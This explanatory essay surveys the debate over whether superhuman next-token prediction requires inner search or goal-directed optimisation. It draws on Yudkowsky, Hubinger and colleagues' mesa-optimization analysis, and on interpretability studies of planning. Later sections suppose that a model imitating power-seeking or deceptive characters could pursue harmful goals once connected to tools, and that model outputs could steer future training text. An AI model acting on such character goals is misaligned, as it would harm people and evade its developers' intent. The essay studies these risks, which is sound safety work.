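Yudkowsky pointed out in a 2023 post that text can be much harder to predict than to write. He was writing for people who thought that a model trained on human text could never become more capable than the humans who wrote it. Suppose a web page lists 8,633 followed by its prime factors, 89 and 97. The writer only had to choose two primes and multiply them. A model reading from left to right sees the product first, so it has to factor 8,633 to predict the rest. Nobody knows a practical way to do this when the primes are large enough.

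Scientific papers are a more ordinary example. Researchers already know how their experiment turned out when they write the results section, but a model has to predict the outcome from the description of the method. A writer can also spend an hour on a verse that the model has to predict one forward pass at a time.

Yudkowsky's examples show that the training task still rewards improvement beyond the human level, but not that any model will improve that far. In the discussion that followed, Yudkowsky said he was answering the argument that imitating human text can't produce abilities that humans lack. One critic replied that he still had to show that existing architectures could become that good at prediction.

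The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made a similar point in a reply to Yudkowsky. His example was a game of rock-paper-scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which is extremely hard. But someone who ignores the message and plays at random still wins a third of the time, however hard perfect play is. Jan Kulveit, another researcher, added that both people and models have limited resources, so only some predictions are worth the effort. A model would gain little by using much of its capacity to factor numbers on a few web pages.

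In another reply, a commenter called titotal argued that a chess model trained only on human games would learn to play like a human, and that Stockfish would easily beat it. Tom Shlomi answered that the order of the text matters. If the training data gave the winner before the moves, people could tell the model that White wins and have it predict the moves. A good enough predictor could then play better than the humans it learned from.

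Even if a model reached superhuman prediction, it might not have to search. Search is a natural way to factor 8,633, by trying one prime after another until one divides it. Other problems that seem to require working backwards have direct solutions. If two numbers add up to 30 and differ by 4, the larger is half of 34, which is 17, so the other is 13. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, a 2022 essay, gives the example of Gauss-Jordan elimination, which solves systems of linear equations without trying any candidates.

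Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for factoring. A transformer with a fixed number of layers could factor numbers of every length in one pass only if factoring were in the complexity class TC0, which would make much of today's encryption easy to break. So some of the predictions that most clearly call for search are also among the ones a single pass is least likely to get right. Yudkowsky's argument gives strong reason to doubt that predictors are limited to human ability, but much weaker reason to think a superhuman predictor must contain search.

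### Better than people at what?

In one sense, language models are already superhuman predictors. In *Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"*, the forum users dxu and habryka discussed what a model must learn to imitate people. Habryka expected it to become vastly better than any person at predicting the next token and to remember far more facts. But he thought it would keep falling into traps that people avoid because feedback over many words and actions has shaped their thinking. Dxu suggested that a model might therefore need human-level intelligence internally before its writing could match a person's.

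A model's average score can hide this difference. A reader of Yudkowsky's post observed that people care whether a model knows which country completes "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of". Training, however, gives equal weight to predicting "capital" after "the".

Training usually scores each prediction by log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Suppose a proof has 1,000 tokens and one of them reveals the key idea. If a model finds the idea, its probability for that token might rise from 1 to 90 per cent, which lowers the total loss by ln(90), or about 4.5. Suppose a second model misses the idea but raises the probability of each of the other 999 tokens by a factor of 1.01, for example from 50 to 50.5 per cent. Its total loss falls by 999 × ln(1.01), or about 9.9, so it predicts the proof better overall than the first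 model.

So a model could predict text better than everyone on average by knowing more about names, notation and style. The argument is convincing for this kind of knowledge, which suits heuristics well. It is much less convincing for the few tokens that depend on a new discovery, because nobody has shown that a large collection of rules can predict them in one pass.

Christiano suggested testing where a model's ability comes from by asking it to predict how a news story will turn out, and separately asking it to predict what a person would write while thinking the question through. If the written reasoning yields better forecasts, some of the model's ability comes from copying useful human steps. Christiano expected such copying to remain useful until models were far more capable, and to stop mattering only in the limit of very good prediction. A model that worked this way could be an excellent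 forecaster by reproducing the searches that people carry out in writing.

### When training would favour search

In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues asked when training would produce a network that searches rather than applies stored rules. They thought many networks of the time were probably collections of finely tuned heuristics, because developers spent far more computing power on training a model than on running it. They expected search to become more useful as situations became more varied.

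They illustrated this with a simple model. Training can do a total of P bits of selection, where each bit cuts the set of possible behaviours in half. There are N situations, and each requires completely different behaviour. If the network learns to search, it can do a further x bits of selection whenever it meets a situation, but learning to do this uses up f(x) bits of the training. The total selection in each situation is then

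(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose, with invented numbers, that training provides 1,000 bits and that learning a search takes 500 of them. The search then does 10 bits of selection each time it runs.

| Number of situations | Bits per situation with rules only | Bits per situation with search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 60 |
| 50 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 | 10 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10.5 |

When there are few situations, training does better to put everything into rules, but with more than 50, search does better because the network can use all 10 bits on the current situation.

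The argument is weak where it assumes that every situation requires completely different behaviour. If each rule instead helps in 100 of the 1,000 situations, the calculation is the same as for 10 distinct situations, and rules again do better than search. Arithmetic reuses many rules in this way, as with Claude's rules for pairs of last digits. Whether the diversity of text favours search therefore depends on how much text combines familiar parts in new ways.

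Hubinger and colleagues also argued that training tends to favour compact solutions, and that search can be very compact. A short program that can find a route through any maze takes up less space than a list of every turn in a long one. They added that a model of human behaviour might need some machinery for weighing options, because people weigh options, and could then use it for other purposes. Both reasons seem to apply to a model trained on human text. They expected limits on computing time to favour rules worked out during training, but a memory of earlier states to favour search. A transformer's fixed depth therefore favours rules. The transformer can use its earlier activations, but each new pass has to start again from the first layer.

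*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* develops the point about computing time. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly makes small changes to a network's weights to reduce its errors. According to the essay, people associate simplicity with search because programmers value short programs. An extreme case is bogosort, which sorts a list by shuffling it at random until it is in order. The program is very short, but a list of ten different numbers has 3,628,800 possible orders, and only one of them is sorted. A neural network has a fixed amount of computation, however long its method would be as a program, so any computation it uses for search is unavailable for better rules.

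A large search within one pass is also difficult for a transformer because each layer applies its weights only once at each position in the text. To compare ten possible continuations at the same position in the same layer, the network would need ten copies of whatever evaluates them, or it would have to spread the work over other positions. A small search may still be possible within one pass.

According to the essay, training may produce search where a task has few regularities to exploit, such as solving random mazes. The Sokoban networks fit this exception, and they also had the recurrent memory that Hubinger and colleagues expected to help. The evidence from chess is less clear. Hubinger and colleagues thought that to play chess well without a separate search program, a network would plausibly have to learn something like tree search, following branching lines of play. Networks have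 since reached grandmaster level without such a program, and a similar network looks ahead, but nobody has found it carrying out a full tree search.

Part of this disagreement is about what "search" means. The essay uses it for evaluating many candidates and choosing the best. In a reply, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth defined it as a method that can take problems from a broad class and return good solutions. He saw trying every option as one inefficient way to do this, since people solving problems spend most of their time on subproblems, abstractions and analogies. The essay's author agreed that people might evaluate only a few dozen possibilities directly, but would call that "not very search-like". A superhuman predictor could meet Wentworth's definition without comparing many candidates, so the conclusion of the four-step argument is easier to defend under the essay's definition.

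### Whether training finds search in practice

Researchers have also tested whether transformers can learn to search. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* trained small transformers to find connections between points in a graph. They learned to search when the training examples had the right distribution, so the architecture doesn't rule it out. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes a transformer that carries out depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it goes before backing up and trying another. With k layers, it can look ahead

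1 + 2ᵏ⁻³

steps. That is 3 steps with four layers, 9 with six and 129 with ten, so a network with modest depth could in principle look quite far ahead. The paper proves that gradient-based training can find this solution, but only from suitable examples with the steps written out. Ordinary text includes some worked solutions, but nobody has selected it to teach depth-first search.

Prediction does give a model a reason to look ahead. To predict the next move in a chess game, it helps to know what the player is planning. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* describes another reason. A transformer's predictions at later positions use information computed at earlier ones, so training also adjusts the earlier computation to improve the later predictions. A model can therefore learn to give up some accuracy on the current token if this improves its predictions further on.

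Training could therefore teach a model to look ahead without teaching it to compare alternatives. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, studied both in artificial grammars, route-finding tasks and ordinary text. How far ahead the models planned depended on the task. The models also kept information about unused correct continuations. Search requires such information, but its presence is weak evidence of search, because a model that assigns probabilities to several next words has to keep information about more than one of them.

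Evidence from small models may also be misleading. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) gave Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, a rhyming task on which Anthropic's researchers had found planning in Claude. Gemma also produced the rhyme, but the study found no sign that it had planned ahead. Someone who examined only Gemma might conclude that language models improvise their rhymes. Likewise, the rules that Llama3-8B uses for small sums may be a poor guide to how a much larger model predicts the next step of a proof.

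### Rules are easier to find than search

Researchers may also have found more heuristics than search because heuristics are easier to find. The LessWrong post acknowledges this as a streetlight effect, the tendency to look where looking is easiest. A plot of a single neuron's activity can reveal a heuristic, such as the one for answers between 150 and 180. To find search, researchers would have to identify several candidates, the model's evaluation of each, and the effect of those evaluations on its choice, all of which may be in different layers and at different positions.

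*Clarifying mesa-optimization* warns against expecting a network to have a separate search module. Search could be spread across the network and mixed with everything else it does. An experimenter who switched off one neuron at a time might then find many small rules but miss the search.

Suppose half of all large models search, and current methods would detect it in a fifth of those that do (both numbers are invented). If researchers examine one model and find no search, the probability that it searches falls only from 50 to about 44 per cent. Finding heuristics in the model would hardly change that probability, because we would expect to find them whether or not it searches.

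More fundamentally, a system that follows simple rules can still be searching, because the two descriptions can apply at different levels. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes a similar point about prediction. If an AI is a next-token predictor at one level, a person at that same level is a predictor of what their senses will receive next. We still say that a person comparing two routes home is planning. The Sokoban networks are an example in AI, since their local rules together perform a search.

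This objection shows that the argument's fourth step doesn't follow from its third, though it isn't evidence that any particular model searches. Even if rules alone were enough for superhuman prediction, some of those rules might together carry out a search. *Searching for Searching for Search* treats heuristics and search as two ends of a spectrum and suggests that heuristics could accumulate during training into better and better approximations of search. If so, adding rules in the second step could be how a model learns to search.

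### Goals without search

The argument's conclusion also combines search with goal-directedness, though they can occur separately. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* explicitly leaves room for goal-directed control without search. A thermostat, for example, acts on the gap between the actual and chosen temperatures. As a more impressive example, the paper suggests AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II very well, probably without evaluating many possibilities before it acts.

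A language model can also produce goal-directed text by predicting someone who has goals. Several readers of Yudkowsky's post preferred to see language models as simulators, an idea from the pseudonymous writer janus. On this view, a model learns how text develops, much as a physicist learns how matter moves, and can use this knowledge to continue a text about almost anything. The laws of physics apply to a person trying to win a chess game but don't favour either player. Similarly, a model could write a determined chess player's moves in one text and the opponent's moves in another, without preferring that either player win.

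The goals in such a text belong to the character, but they can still have effects outside the text. If someone connects the model to a computer and carries out the character's decisions, the system may pursue the character's goal for as long as the model keeps predicting that character. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* raises this possibility for a model trained to predict people or machines that seek power or deceive others. The model might produce the character's decisions with heuristics learned from human behaviour, without any search of its own. A model that predicts better would imitate characters more accurately, including skilful and harmful ones.

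During ordinary training on a fixed collection of text, a model's predictions don't affect the text it sees next, so it gains nothing by making the world more predictable. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* argues that this changes when people publish what models write. Suppose a model produces a good explanation of a formula, people repeat it in papers and blogs, and a later model trains on those pages. Training then strengthens the computation behind the explanation, partly because the earlier model helped to spread it. Over several generations, this could favour outputs that bring the world's text closer to what models predict. The essay presents this effect as a possibility, and it requires many people to copy the text, but it doesn't depend on search inside the model.

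### Unnecessary search and absent search

Even if someone repaired the argument and proved that superhuman prediction is possible without search, training might still produce a model that searches. Many different settings of a network's weights can predict equally well, and some may implement search even if others don't. Conversely, training might never produce search, and the resulting models might never become superhuman predictors. Whether superhuman prediction requires search is therefore a separate question from whether training produces it, and evidence on one may not settle the other.

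A single superhuman predictor that works without search would disprove the claim that every such predictor must contain an optimiser, but it would not refute Hubinger and colleagues' argument that some training conditions favour search. Their warning depends only on a realistic chance that training will produce search in some advanced system.

A developer who calls a model safe because it doesn't search needs evidence about that model or the training that actually produced it. Showing that a different model could do the same job without searching isn't enough. A reader of Yudkowsky's post noted in a later review that developers now add many other kinds of training, so a model trained only to predict human text has become a somewhat academic case. For example, reinforcement learning on checkable answers can reward a model for searching in the text it writes.

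If search is unnecessary, a developer might be able to discourage it without losing much accuracy, perhaps by limiting the computation a model can do before each answer. This could be worthwhile because search may find extreme plans unlike anything the model did in training, which is the main concern about search in *Searching for Searching for Search*. But limiting the computation in each forward pass wouldn't prevent search in written reasoning.

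The developer would also need to show that the model's outputs don't reliably push towards a harmful outcome. A model without search could fail this test if it imitated a character with harmful goals, while a route planner that searches thousands of roads could pass it.
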